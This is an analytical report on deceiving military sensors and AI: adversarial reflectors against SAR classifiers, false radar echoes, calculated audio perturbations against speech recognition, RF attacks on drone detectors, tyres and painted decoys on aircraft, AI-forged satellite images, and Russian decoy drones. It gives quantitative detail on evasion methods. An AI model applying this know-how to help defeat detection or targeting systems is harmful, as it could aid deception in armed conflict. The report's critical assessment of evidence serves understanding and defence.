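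The attack assumes full knowledge of the classifier, although reflectors calculated for one model fooled another in 76.9% of cases. It also changes only the label the classifier assigns. This might help an army pass off a howitzer as a bulldozer, but the radar image would still show a vehicle, with up to four bright points added.

The most similar physical experiments had other purposes. In *Omnidirectional Transponder for Narrow-band Radar Calibration* (2026), a radar on a drone flew past two corner reflectors and a transponder, a device that receives a pulse and sends it back. The radar measured the distance to all three. In *Programmable Electromagnetic Space via Metasurface Clusters* (2026), panels whose reflection can be adjusted electronically closely reproduced the radar signatures of three objects in a test chamber. Such panels might one day replace fixed reflectors, but the test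 did not involve SAR.

### False echoes from a transmitter

A transmitter can make a radar show objects where there are none. It records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy after a delay. Since the radar calculates distance from the delay, each extra microsecond makes the false object appear 150 metres farther away.

The signal has to be a copy of the radar's pulse because the receiver compares everything that arrives with that pulse. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) explains that a copy keeps the pulse's internal pattern, so the comparison concentrates its energy into a sharp peak, as it does for a real echo. For the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, this raises a copy's power about 3,000-fold relative to random noise (a pulse length of 5 microseconds multiplied by a bandwidth of 591 megahertz).

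SAR makes the task harder because a false truck appears as a sharp point only if its echoes have the right phase for thousands of pulses in a row. With a 3.1-centimetre wavelength, an error of 8 millimetres in the assumed distance to the aircraft turns a peak into a trough, so the attacker has to track the radar very accurately.

This fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that false echoes exploit radar itself and so mislead people as well as software. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, provide some support from a related technology, the short-range scanners that airports use to find hidden weapons. They recorded about 40,000 false signals with two small radars in a laboratory, then used them to simulate attacks on ten methods of forming an image, five of which used neural networks.

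The methods without neural networks were easier to fool. To erase an object from the image, the attacker needed on average 0.23 times the radar's signal power against these methods, but 4.6 times against the neural ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because three of the neural methods worked only on simulated data, but it shows that the attack doesn't depend on a neural network. The attacker also knew the scanner's exact timing and position, which are much easier to learn beside an airport scanner than below an aircraft.

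False echoes may be detectable. In the calibration flight, the transponder's echo was much wider than a reflector's because the device handled a narrower band of frequencies. *SATEN* (Doom, Szul and Borth) reports that ordinary classifiers performed poorly on false vehicles in SAR images, but one specially trained on such images distinguished real from false with more than 99.9% accuracy. Training such a classifier requires examples of the enemy's false vehicles, and a better transmitter might produce different ones.

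A transmitter can also give away its own position. FAS's *An X reveals a Diamond* describes how an Israeli analyst adjusted images from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites and noticed coloured X shapes, caused by ground radars on similar frequencies, including those of Patriot air-defence batteries. Nobody was trying to deceive the satellites, but a strong deceptive signal could leave a similar mark.

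### Five versions of the same voices

In Zhang and colleagues' radio scenario, one side sends spoken messages and the other records them. Software then tries to identify the speaker and transcribe the words. The sender wants to defeat the software while keeping the message understandable to a human colleague.

The calculated attack used a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. An attacker with full knowledge of a transcription model can use it to add faint noise that makes the model write a sentence the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues recorded "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that the software transcribed "continue forward". People could not hear the difference. The calculation took about a minute for each second of speech, so a ten-second message would take about ten minutes to prepare.

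They compared this attack with three crude changes, using Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers and a system that identifies voices from a list.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of sound measurements per second. Cutting it by only 10% made identification much worse, although listeners noticed nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the defender could convert every recording to one low rate and train a model for that rate, but they do not report testing this.

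They conclude that the calculated attack was less effective than traditional signal changes, even in the best case for the attacker. The table doesn't really show this, because they calculated the attack to mislead a transcription model but scored it on identifying speakers, partly because few trained transcription models were available. The 70% therefore measures how much the attack disrupted a task it was not designed to disrupt. In their digital tests, it succeeded in misleading the transcription model every time.

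The recordings altered by the calculated attack were also much harder to tell from the originals in a statistical plot than those with static, lower volume or a reduced sampling rate, which formed clearly separate groups.

### Why the calculated speech failed by radio

When Zhang and colleagues played an altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, the attack stopped working. They blame a combination of recording and background noise.

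The way the attack is built makes this likely. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes software that starts with a distortion that works and makes it quieter until nobody can hear it. This leaves the distortion barely strong enough to work. Suppose the model writes the correct sentence when a score is above zero, and the attack lowers the score from 5 to −0.5. If the microphone and radio together remove a fifth of the attack's effect, the score rises to 0.6 and the transcript is correct again.

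In another test, they sent both altered and unaltered recordings through a small radio. The received sound had so much static that the software couldn't transcribe either kind properly. Because the unaltered speech failed too, the test shows that the radio link was bad but not whether the calculated attack was fragile.

### Attacks that survive the air

Later methods calculate the alteration to allow for changes to the signal in transit, as expectation over transformation does for printed patterns. For example, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds simulated echoes and background speech at each step of the calculation. Success can still drop sharply when the audio is played aloud. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports one attack on speaker verification that worked in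 98% of digital trials but 50% of trials through a loudspeaker.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) included the control missing from RAND's radio test, a measurement of errors on unaltered speech. The researchers played 100 English sentences through a loudspeaker, recorded them on smartphones and transcribed the recordings. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It was 7.45% for unaltered speech and 78.23% for altered speech, so the playback alone caused few of the errors.

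These tests used loudspeakers and microphones in rooms. A military radio link adds static and fading, and digital radios usually compress speech, discarding detail that listeners don't need. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) treats compression as the main difficulty, even for an attacker who knows the compression method and the target model. No published test appears to have sent speech with calculated alterations over a realistic military link.

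The strongest evidence that a calculated signal can still work after radio transmission comes from an experiment that did not involve speech. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked software that turns radio signals into images and looks for the patterns of particular drones. They calculated a weak signal with about a tenth of the drone's signal power and transmitted it from a separate device. They had included random time shifts in the calculation because the two transmitters were not synchronised.

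In over-the-air tests, five detectors missed 0.2% to 9.6% of one drone model's signals without the calculated signal and 71.5% to 100% with it. The attacker had trained substitute models of the same five designs but had no access to the detectors. The drones stood idle in an office, 3 to 7 metres from the antenna, so it is unclear how well the signal would work on a flying drone a kilometre away. The researchers published over-the-air results for only one drone model, and in their digital tests the attack barely affected some detectors' ability to find a different drone model.

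### When calculation is worth the effort

Static did more damage than the calculated attack in RAND's speaker test, but in the digital tests by Gazit and colleagues, random noise as strong as the calculated signal had almost no effect. The results are compatible because RAND's static only had to leave the message understandable to a colleague, whereas Gazit and colleagues held their noise to a tenth of the drone's power. Noise from a powerful enough transmitter would drown out the drone's signal, but it would also drown out other drones nearby, and the operators would realise they were being jammed. The calculated signal left the other drones mostly detectable.

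The scanner experiment by Dorje and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Random signals with ten times the radar's power produced blank images, which would make an airport guard suspicious. Calculated signals could replace one object in the image with another of the attacker's choice. Against methods without neural networks, this took on average 0.38 times the radar's power.

Calculation thus seems most useful to an attacker who has little power, needs to go unnoticed or wants the enemy to believe something specific. A crude change can usually only garble a message, and some attacks that researchers design against speech software do no more than that. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "the emperor had a mean temper" became "syempre Hanuman Temple". Garbling like this can keep a message out of a keyword search, but it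 won't persuade an enemy that a retreating unit is advancing.

A sender who only wants to stay unidentified has less reason to calculate changes to the speech, because reducing the sampling rate requires neither a copy of the enemy's model nor a ten-minute wait before a ten-second message. A drone operator may have an even simpler option in sending commands through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio control signal to detect.

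## Tyres on Russian bombers and a disputed painted helicopter in Iran

In the summer of 2023, Russia began putting car tyres on its parked bombers. The most popular explanation is that they confuse missiles that recognise a target from a stored picture. If so, the tyres are a very crude physical attack. Nobody seems to have calculated where to put them, and the software they would have to fool may be much simpler than a neural network.

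### How a missile matches a picture

A missile's seeker is the sensor that guides it over the last part of its flight. The War Zone's September 2023 article *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* draws on a Ukrainian official to describe the seeker on the land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune missile. The missile uses GPS to reach a chosen location. An infrared camera, which records heat rather than visible light, then searches for something that matches a preloaded picture. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match. Radio jamming has little effect on the camera, and the camera emits no signal that could reveal the missile.

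How the Neptune decides what counts as a match is not public. A standard method is normalised correlation, which gives two pictures a similarity score r:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the stored picture, bᵢ is its brightness in the live view, and ā and b̄ are the averages. The top of the fraction is large when the same pixels are bright in both pictures. The bottom removes the effect of contrast, so r always lies between −1 and 1. The software slides the stored picture across the live view, calculates r at each position, and accepts the position with the highest r if that value passes a threshold.

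Take a picture of 5 by 5 pixels in which a plus sign of nine bright pixels represents an aircraft on dark tarmac. Bright pixels have the value 1 and dark ones 0. If the live view is identical, r is 1. Now suppose that something on the wings makes all four wing pixels as dark as the tarmac, so that only the five pixels of the fuselage stand out:

r = 3.2 / √(5.76 × 4) ≈ 0.67

With a threshold of 0.8, the missile would reject the aircraft. Its designers could lower the threshold to 0.6, but then the missile might accept a shed.

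An even cover works much less well than a patchy one. If a tarpaulin dimmed all nine aircraft pixels from 1 to 0.3, r would still be 1, because the formula ignores contrast. (In a real image, a shape that faint could start to disappear into the noise.)

### Tyres at Engels

Satellite images from late August 2023 showed tyres on bombers at Engels-2, an airbase about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone counted at least five Tu-95 propeller bombers and three Tu-160 jets with tyres on the fuselage. Some of the Tu-95s also had tyres along the wings.

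The War Zone's case for image matching depends mostly on timing. Ukraine first used the land-attack Neptune on 23 August, against an air-defence system in Crimea, and a close-up of a tyre-covered Tu-95 dates from 28 August. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked Engels with simple long-range drones before then, and no tyres had appeared. But The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) notes that Engels is at least 600 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, while the Neptune's range is thought to be about 400. The War Zone acknowledged the gap and suggested that Ukraine could close it with a smaller warhead and more fuel. Ukraine also had Western Storm Shadow missiles with a similar seeker, but the donors did not let it fire them into Russia. As far as is publicly known, Ukraine had no image-matching missile that could hit Engels when the tyres appeared.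 Russia may have been preparing for one, or the tyres may have had another purpose.

Other explanations appeared within days. In a CNN report, *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, Cotovio and Mezzofiore quoted a researcher who thought the tyres might stop fragments from a warhead exploding above the aircraft. A drone manufacturer told them that tyres might reduce the aircraft's heat signature, but that infrared cameras would still detect the aircraft. The toy example partly supports this doubt, since an evenly fainter aircraft still matches. A NATO official believed the tyres were a defence against drones, but added, "We don't know if this will have any effect."

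The Aviationist noticed that one of the covered Tu-95s lacked an engine and another lacked propellers, so the tyres might have been counterweights. But car tyres would probably be too light. A Tu-95 engine weighs about 3,000 kilograms, so 50 tyres would have to weigh 60 kilograms each to match it, roughly six times as much as a normal car tyre. The Aviationist also raised the possibility that these were retired aircraft serving as decoys, which would explain the missing parts but not why anyone would make a decoy harder to recognise.

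According to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, Russia has never explained why it puts tyres on its aircraft. The closest thing to a Russian explanation is a 2025 complaint by the military correspondent Yuri Kotenok, quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider’s Web*, that officials had used tyres to protect aircraft from drones instead of building hangars. His complaint doesn't establish whether the tyres were meant as armour or camouflage.

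Whatever their purpose, Russia evidently thought the tyres worth some trouble. Crews have to remove them before each flight and put them back afterwards, and The War Zone notes that the tyres would feed any fire that a small drone started.

### What the US official said

Schuyler Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In CSIS's transcript *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she offered a "classic unclassified example" of a plane seen from above. If someone puts tyres on its wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." Many later accounts treat the question as settled by Moore, but the transcript supports only this narrower claim.

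She did not mention Russia, missiles or anyone's reasons for using tyres. But the same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as confirmation of its own theory. In June 2025, The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) cited Moore for the claim that the tyres are meant to confuse AI targeting software. The various reports that give this explanation therefore rely mostly on her one remark.

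Moore was also talking about a different kind of software, models that sift large amounts of imagery for analysts. Such a model has learned from many pictures of aircraft, whereas an image-matching seeker may compare the view with a single stored picture, so tyres could defeat one and not the other.

Her remark is still some evidence, because she worked with people who use these models. But she gave no figures, and it is unclear whether she was describing test results or just giving a familiar example.

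### Looking for a measured effect

There appears to be no public measurement of the tyres' effect on either a seeker or a detector. A rough calculation suggests that they would have little effect on a seeker that used plain correlation. The Aviationist reported about 50 tyres on one Tu-95. A car tyre 65 centimetres across covers about a third of a square metre, so 50 of them cover about 17 square metres, or less than 6% of the bomber's wing area of roughly 300 square metres. In a finer-grained version of the toy example, hiding 6% of the aircraft lowers the score only to about 0.95.

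The tyres could matter more than this if they looked much hotter or colder than the metal, because a few extreme pixels have a large effect on the formula's result. A seeker that relied on edges might also do worse than one that compared whole areas. But if the stored picture included taxiways and buildings, the aircraft would be a small part of it and the tyres would have little effect.

The nearest published result for detectors is in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), which describes digital tests of patches pasted onto aircraft in overhead images. Patches calculated to fool the detector hid the whole plane from it, while random patches of similar size had a much smaller effect. Tyres that ground crews lay out by eye are closer to the random patches, but the comparison is loose because the tyres are spread over much of the aircraft.

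On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia by truck and launched close to the bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared video with satellite images and concluded that the drones destroyed 12 aircraft, including seven Tu-95s, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Ukraine claimed 41. Some of the targets had covers. *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (Newdick, 2025) shows a drone's view of a Tu-22M3 bomber with tyres and rubber matting on its wings. The Moscow Times describes drones landing on two A-50 radar aircraft, one covered with tyres and the other with what look like sandbags.

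But Janes thinks human operators probably steered the drones over the last stretch, and tyres wouldn't stop a person from recognising a bomber. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, said it combined manual control with AI, and that some drones that lost their signal switched to AI on a pre-planned route. This could mean little more than steering to stored coordinates. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, adds that developers trained the drones' software at a bomber museum in Poltava. If that software picked out tyre-covered bombers by itself, the tyres failed. Nobody has published how many drones flew on AI, how many of those missed or whether their targets had tyres.

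The raid provides more evidence about tyres as armour. The Moscow Times describes tyre-covered wings at Olenya airbase, where Janes counts five aircraft destroyed. Neither source links the tyres to particular wrecks, but the covers clearly didn't save the base's aircraft.

The tyres did mislead some people, though perhaps not the intended ones. According to Newdick, some observers studying images of the bases after the raid appear to have mistaken tyres for scorch marks and so counted damage that wasn't there.

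Commercial satellites photographed the same bombers before and after the tyres appeared, so a researcher could test Moore's claim about detectors fairly cheaply by running several detectors on both sets of images and comparing how many aircraft they found. Testing The War Zone's claim about seekers would require infrared images taken from a missile's approach path.

### Retraining, and the next disguise

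Moore argued that an analyst who notices the tyres should be able to label new pictures of covered aircraft and use them to retrain the model to recognise aircraft with tyres. She described a planned exercise in which five groups of users would try this without help from the companies' engineers. She warned that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can respond the next day by putting something else on top of the aircraft.

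Suppose that retraining takes u days after each change of disguise, and that the enemy then needs c days to notice and adopt a new one. If each new disguise works completely until the model catches up, the share of the time for which the model is blind is

u / (u + c)

If retraining takes 180 days and a new disguise takes 7, the model is blind 96% of the time. If retraining takes 3 days, this falls to 30%. The 7-day and 3-day figures are invented, and assuming complete blindness is pessimistic, since a model trained on several disguises may be better at recognising the next. The calculation shows why Moore cared more about the speed of updates than about any one model's accuracy.

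A disguise can itself give away the target. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, found that patches calculated to hide vehicles were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles themselves. Nobody has tested this with tyres, but rows of tyres in the shape of a bomber might also be easy to detect, because few other things on an airfield look like them.

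The same contest continued in 2026 with Russian military vehicles painted in bold stripes. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab, the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images a drone's AI model learned from. He expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life" because the model's owners can retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles, though the army can then change the stripes.

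For a missile that stores a picture, loading a new picture that includes the tyres is the equivalent of retraining. This could be quicker than retraining, but the picture has to be taken after the tyres were last rearranged, and a ground crew can rearrange 50 tyres in an afternoon.

### Painted bombers at Russian bases

Russia also used decoys to simulate aircraft that did not exist. RBC-Ukraine's *Russians painting Tu-95 decoys at the Engels airbase* (2023) describes a satellite image from 29 September 2023 that shows flat silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac, one with tyres. The silhouettes were probably painted, though they may have been cloth.

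A flat picture of an aircraft can match a stored image well when seen from directly above. It matches less well when the camera moves, because the raised parts of a real aircraft would shift against the ground behind them. It also casts no shadow, and a painted shadow points the right way for only a short part of the day.

British intelligence counted similar paintings at 12 or more other Russian bases, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, and noticed a simpler flaw in them: Russian helicopters regularly landed on the painted fighters. A single image might have fooled an analyst, but the landings would have exposed the paintings over a week of images. The War Zone similarly quotes General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, as saying in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is not enough, because a decoy also has to imitate the pattern of activity around a real aircraft.

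### The helicopter video of 4 March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 4 March the Israeli military posted two videos on X. One showed a strike on a Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter belonging to the Iranian army, according to The Jewish Chronicle (2026). Viewers soon suggested that Israel had bombed a painting of a helicopter.

NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* describes the dispute over the grainy, black-and-white infrared footage. Sceptics point out that the rotor blades look the same after the explosion as before it. Others reply that the smoke moves as it would around a solid object. X users also attached a note to one of the sceptical posts, saying that the heat pattern, including cool shadows, would be "difficult to impossible to fake with a painting".

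The unmoved blades are weaker evidence of a painting than they seem. An explosion should leave a crater or a burn on a painting too, so an unchanged image is odd whether the helicopter was real or painted. If it was real, a small warhead that went through the cabin might have left the rotor in place, at least for the few seconds of the video.

The shadows are better evidence, but "impossible" is too strong. Ground that has been in shade stays cooler than ground in the sun, and infrared cameras record the difference. Pale paint also stays cooler in sunlight than dark paint, so someone could use it to imitate a cool shadow, provided the painted shadow pointed the right way when the aircraft arrived.

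Measuring the rotor's movement would be a stronger test. A Mi-17's rotor is roughly 4.5 metres above the ground. If the camera moves from directly overhead to 30 degrees off vertical, the rotor should shift against the landing pad by

4.5 × tan 30° ≈ 2.6 metres

A painted rotor would not move relative to the pad. At least one online viewer thought the blades did move slightly, but nobody seems to have published a measurement.

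Even a clear shift would show only that the object was solid. Most of the online debate considered only a painting or a working helicopter, but a wooden dummy or a scrapped airframe would also cast a real shadow and disturb the smoke. A sharp satellite image showing a wreck might settle the question. Such images became harder to get during the war because Planet Labs, one of the main commercial suppliers, tightened access to its pictures of the region.

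The Israeli military did not respond to the claims, and NDTV found the video still online. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026), a fact-check dated 26 March, found no official confirmation, including from Iran, that the helicopter was a decoy. The shadows and smoke make a painting somewhat less likely than a solid object, but the footage is too poor for much confidence.

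### Forged pictures of painted aircraft

On 5 March, a day after the video, a picture appeared on Telegram that seemed to prove the sceptics right. It looked like a satellite photograph of an Iranian airfield, with two painted jets and, between them, a bomb crater where a third had been. A copy posted on Facebook the next day drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, according to *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* (Islam, 2026). The Facebook caption claimed that Iran had announced the trick and used it at more than a hundred airbases.

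The picture was a forgery. Islam found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI models add to the images they generate. Manojlović reports that a second detection tool gave a 99.8% probability that the picture was AI-generated. The news agency AFP also found visible faults, including a crater surrounded by neat circles and jets that were exact copies of each other and too large for the nearby buildings. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no Iranian statement confirming the tactic.

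The forged picture is not evidence either way about whether the helicopter was real, because someone may have seen the argument over the video and made the picture to fit it.

A jet painted on a runway can deceive any country's satellites, drones and missiles if they view it from the right angle, whereas a forged picture of a painted jet deceives only the people who receive the file. An air force with its own satellite can photograph the same runway and find nothing painted there. The forgery would become a digital attack on that air force only if an intruder inserted it into the data its analysts use.

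Watermarks and copied shapes showed that the image of the airfield was forged. A genuine photograph of a painting on a runway would pass those tests, so an analyst would have to look at the runway again.

Forgers can also alter a genuine image. Iran's Tehran Times published a picture that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets* reports that it was a year-old satellite image of Bahrain, altered with Google's Gemini, and that analysts exposed it by finding the same objects in the same positions in older pictures. Ynet also reports that Iranians used AI to erase bomb damage from commercial images of their own airbases. Such a picture might reassure the public, but it would not fool the air force that dropped the bombs, because that air force could photograph the craters itself.

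### Inflatable aircraft and real ones

Israel and the United States also used decoys before the war, according to Ynet. They reportedly set out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets at Israeli airbases and American facilities in the region, and staged manoeuvres with armoured vehicles, so that Iranian analysts studying satellite images would see only training or defensive preparations. Ynet names no source, gives no numbers and shows no pictures of the decoys.

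Ynet makes a similar claim about Iran, saying the country built false launch sites in the desert with launchers made of fibreglass and wood. Conductive materials supposedly made the launchers reflect radar as a real missile would. Ynet cites American press reports that Israeli and US aircraft bombed such sites more than once, but doesn't say how many sites they bombed or how anyone confirmed that the sites were false.

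A better-sourced account involves real aircraft rather than dummies. In NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), a senior Israeli defence official, speaking anonymously, says American warplanes parked in southern Israel in the days before the attack to draw Iran's attention while Israel prepared its own jets at Ramat David, a base in the north. Israeli generals also kept their cars out of their usual spaces at headquarters on the night of the attack.

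These accounts don't show how much any of this helped. President Trump was publicly suggesting that negotiations were making progress, which may have reassured Iran more than any parked aircraft. American cyber and space operations disrupted Iran's communications and sensors at the start of the attack, so even an analyst who had seen through the deception might have struggled to warn anyone. But because the parked warplanes were real, a sharper image could not have exposed them, as it might have exposed inflatable ones.

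## Decoy drones and dummy soldiers in Ukraine

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities include thousands of cheap decoy drones that look like armed ones on radar. Such a decoy can succeed even if the air-defence crew recognises it a minute later, because they have already fired a missile at it.

Decoys can also make a detector less useful even if it still finds the same share of real targets. Suppose an area contains 10 rocket launchers. A detector reports 9 of them, along with one tractor, so 90% of its reports are right. The enemy then sets out 30 dummies, and the detector reports 27 of them. It still finds the same 9 launchers, but they now make up only 24% of its 37 reports. Analysts who have checked about three false reports for every real one may start skipping reports, and will then probably miss launchers that the detector found. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation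 of European army commanders, counts lost trust in sensors among the main effects of decoys, along with exposing the position of any gun that fires at them.

### How a foam drone returns a strong echo

Russia's two main decoy drones are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both imitate the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar echo similar enough to a Shahed's that air defences treat them as a threat.

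Foam and dry wood reflect little radar energy, so the lens has to supply most of the echo. It is a ball whose refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows radio waves, falls from the centre to the surface:

n(r) = √(2 − (r/R)²)

Here r is the distance from the centre and R is the ball's radius. The refractive index is 1.41 at the centre and 1, the same as air, at the surface. Waves travel more slowly near the centre, so they bend inwards as they cross the ball, and all the waves from one direction meet at a single point on the far side. A metal layer there reflects them along mirror-image paths, and they leave the ball as a parallel beam back towards the radar.

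For a perfect lens, the radar cross section is

σ = 4π³R⁴/λ²

where λ is the wavelength. A ball 20 centimetres across, seen by a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, has a cross section of about 14 square metres. A solid metal ball of the same size has only 0.03 square metres, because it scatters the waves in all directions. Unlike a corner reflector, the lens works equally well from any direction that has metal behind it. But its echo depends on the radar, and at a wavelength of 10 centimetres the same ball would have a cross section of only 1.2 square metres.

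The Russian versions may be much cruder. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with decoy drones* (2024), a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman describes a 3D-printed ball wrapped in foil. Foil over the whole ball would keep radar waves out, and the ball would reflect them no better than a metal one, so either the foil covers only part of the ball or the device isn't a lens.

### How many of the drones are decoys

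In November 2024, the Ukrainian military said that decoys made up as much as half of the drones Russia launched. Most later figures are somewhat lower. The Ukrainian Air Force estimated the share at 40% in October 2025 (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*), and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, put it at 38% for that December. By July 2026 it was 35% to 40% in large attacks, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. On one night in September 2025, however, President Zelenskyy said that nearly half of the 810 drones launched were there to overload air defences (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy*).

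The share may have changed again since July, because Russia has switched much of its production to jet-powered drones. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) gives the Air Force's count for October 2026 as more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones for November, about 44% of them jet-powered. These totals don't separate decoys from armed drones. Jet-powered drones fly at up to 600 kilometres per hour, and radar measures speed, so a slow foam drone can pass for an old Shahed but not for a new jet-powered one.

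Decoys also make it harder to judge how well the air defences are working. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that Ukraine intercepted 81% of all drones in December 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* calculates that hits equalled 17% of all launches that month, but 28% of attack drone launches. The second figure gives a better idea of the danger from an armed drone.

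Decoys may have contributed to the rise in hits during 2025, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other changes. The same analysis puts hits at 2% to 3% of all launches in January and February, 9% in March and between 11.5% and 18.7% from April onwards. Decoys were already common in late 2024, before the rise began. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) dates the arrival of the wooden Parodiya to early 2025, which fits the timing better, but it also describes another possible cause, attacks along several routes at once.

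### What it costs to shoot at a decoy

Maurin puts the price of a decoy drone below $10,000. Frontliner estimates that a Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. According to Maurin, a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. The Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, costs about $2,500.

Suppose that Russia launches 100 drones, half of them decoys, and that Ukraine shoots down every one with a single shot.

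| | Missiles at $500,000 | Interceptor drones at $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on shooting down 50 decoys | $25 million | $125,000 |
| Spent for each dollar of decoy, at $10,000 per decoy | $50 | $0.25 |
| Spent for each dollar of decoy, at $2,500 per decoy | $200 | $1 |

At Maurin's upper price, the 50 decoys cost $500,000. Ukraine spends far more than Russia if it fires missiles at them, but only a quarter as much if it uses interceptor drones. But if a Gerbera costs $2,500, the two sides spend the same, and Ukraine spends more once some interceptors miss. Cheap interceptors therefore remove nearly all of Russia's cost advantage, but whether they give Ukraine the advantage depends on the Gerbera's price, which outsiders can only estimate.

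The sum also counts money spent shooting at decoys as wasted, which isn't quite right. A crew that can't tell the drones apart has an even chance of firing at an armed one, so a $500,000 missile is worth firing if an armed drone would do more than $1 million of damage, which it easily could at a power station. The $25 million is spent because crews don't know which drones are armed, and a crew that held its fire might lose more.

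A defender can run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. If Ukraine had only 60 interceptors that night, it could shoot down all 50 armed drones if they came alone. With 50 decoys among them and no way to tell them apart, it would hit about 30 of each, and 20 armed drones would get through. At Frontliner's prices, the decoys would add only about 4% to the cost of the raid. The table doesn't include the damage from those 20 drones.

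Russia's drones have also become faster. Ukraine expanded its interceptor force in the spring of 2026, and flights by interceptor drones rose by nearly 55% between February and March (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). By May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and Frontliner wrote in July that interceptor drones could not shoot the jets down. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that the share of drones intercepted fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, which meant 160 more hits, and attributes the fall mainly to faster drones. Harasym and colleagues report that Ukraine has developed interceptors for the jets, but in October it still had to refine them and start mass production. Until Ukraine has enough of them, the $2,500 column applies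 mainly to attacks by propeller drones.

According to Maurin, Ukraine now also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

### Decoys with warheads

Russia has made it much riskier for crews to save ammunition by letting drones they recognise as Gerberas pass. The Air Force warned in October 2025 that Gerberas could carry explosives. Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military researchers who displayed captured drones in June 2026 called the Parodiya an imitator but the Gerbera a multi-purpose drone.

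Rushton reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency has since examined the wreckage of a larger version, the Gerbera-2, which has a 25-kilogram warhead, a range of 1,200 kilometres and a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptor drones. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia's Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) describes photographs of a Gerbera-2 with a 10-kilogram warhead and a separate tank of incendiary mixture, so the payload seems to vary.

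When even a few Gerbera decoys carry warheads, air defense crews can no longer tell from the model alone whether a drone is safe to ignore. If one Gerbera in ten is armed, a $2,500 interceptor is still worth using whenever a strike by an armed one would do more than $25,000 of damage.

### Mannequins and a dummy launcher

Russia also uses decoys on the ground against Ukrainian drones. On 9 November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported that Russian troops were setting up false firing positions with mannequins in occupied territory to distract drones that use machine vision (*росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони*, 2026). Miller illustrated the same story with an image from a Telegram channel and warned that AI could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it (*Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

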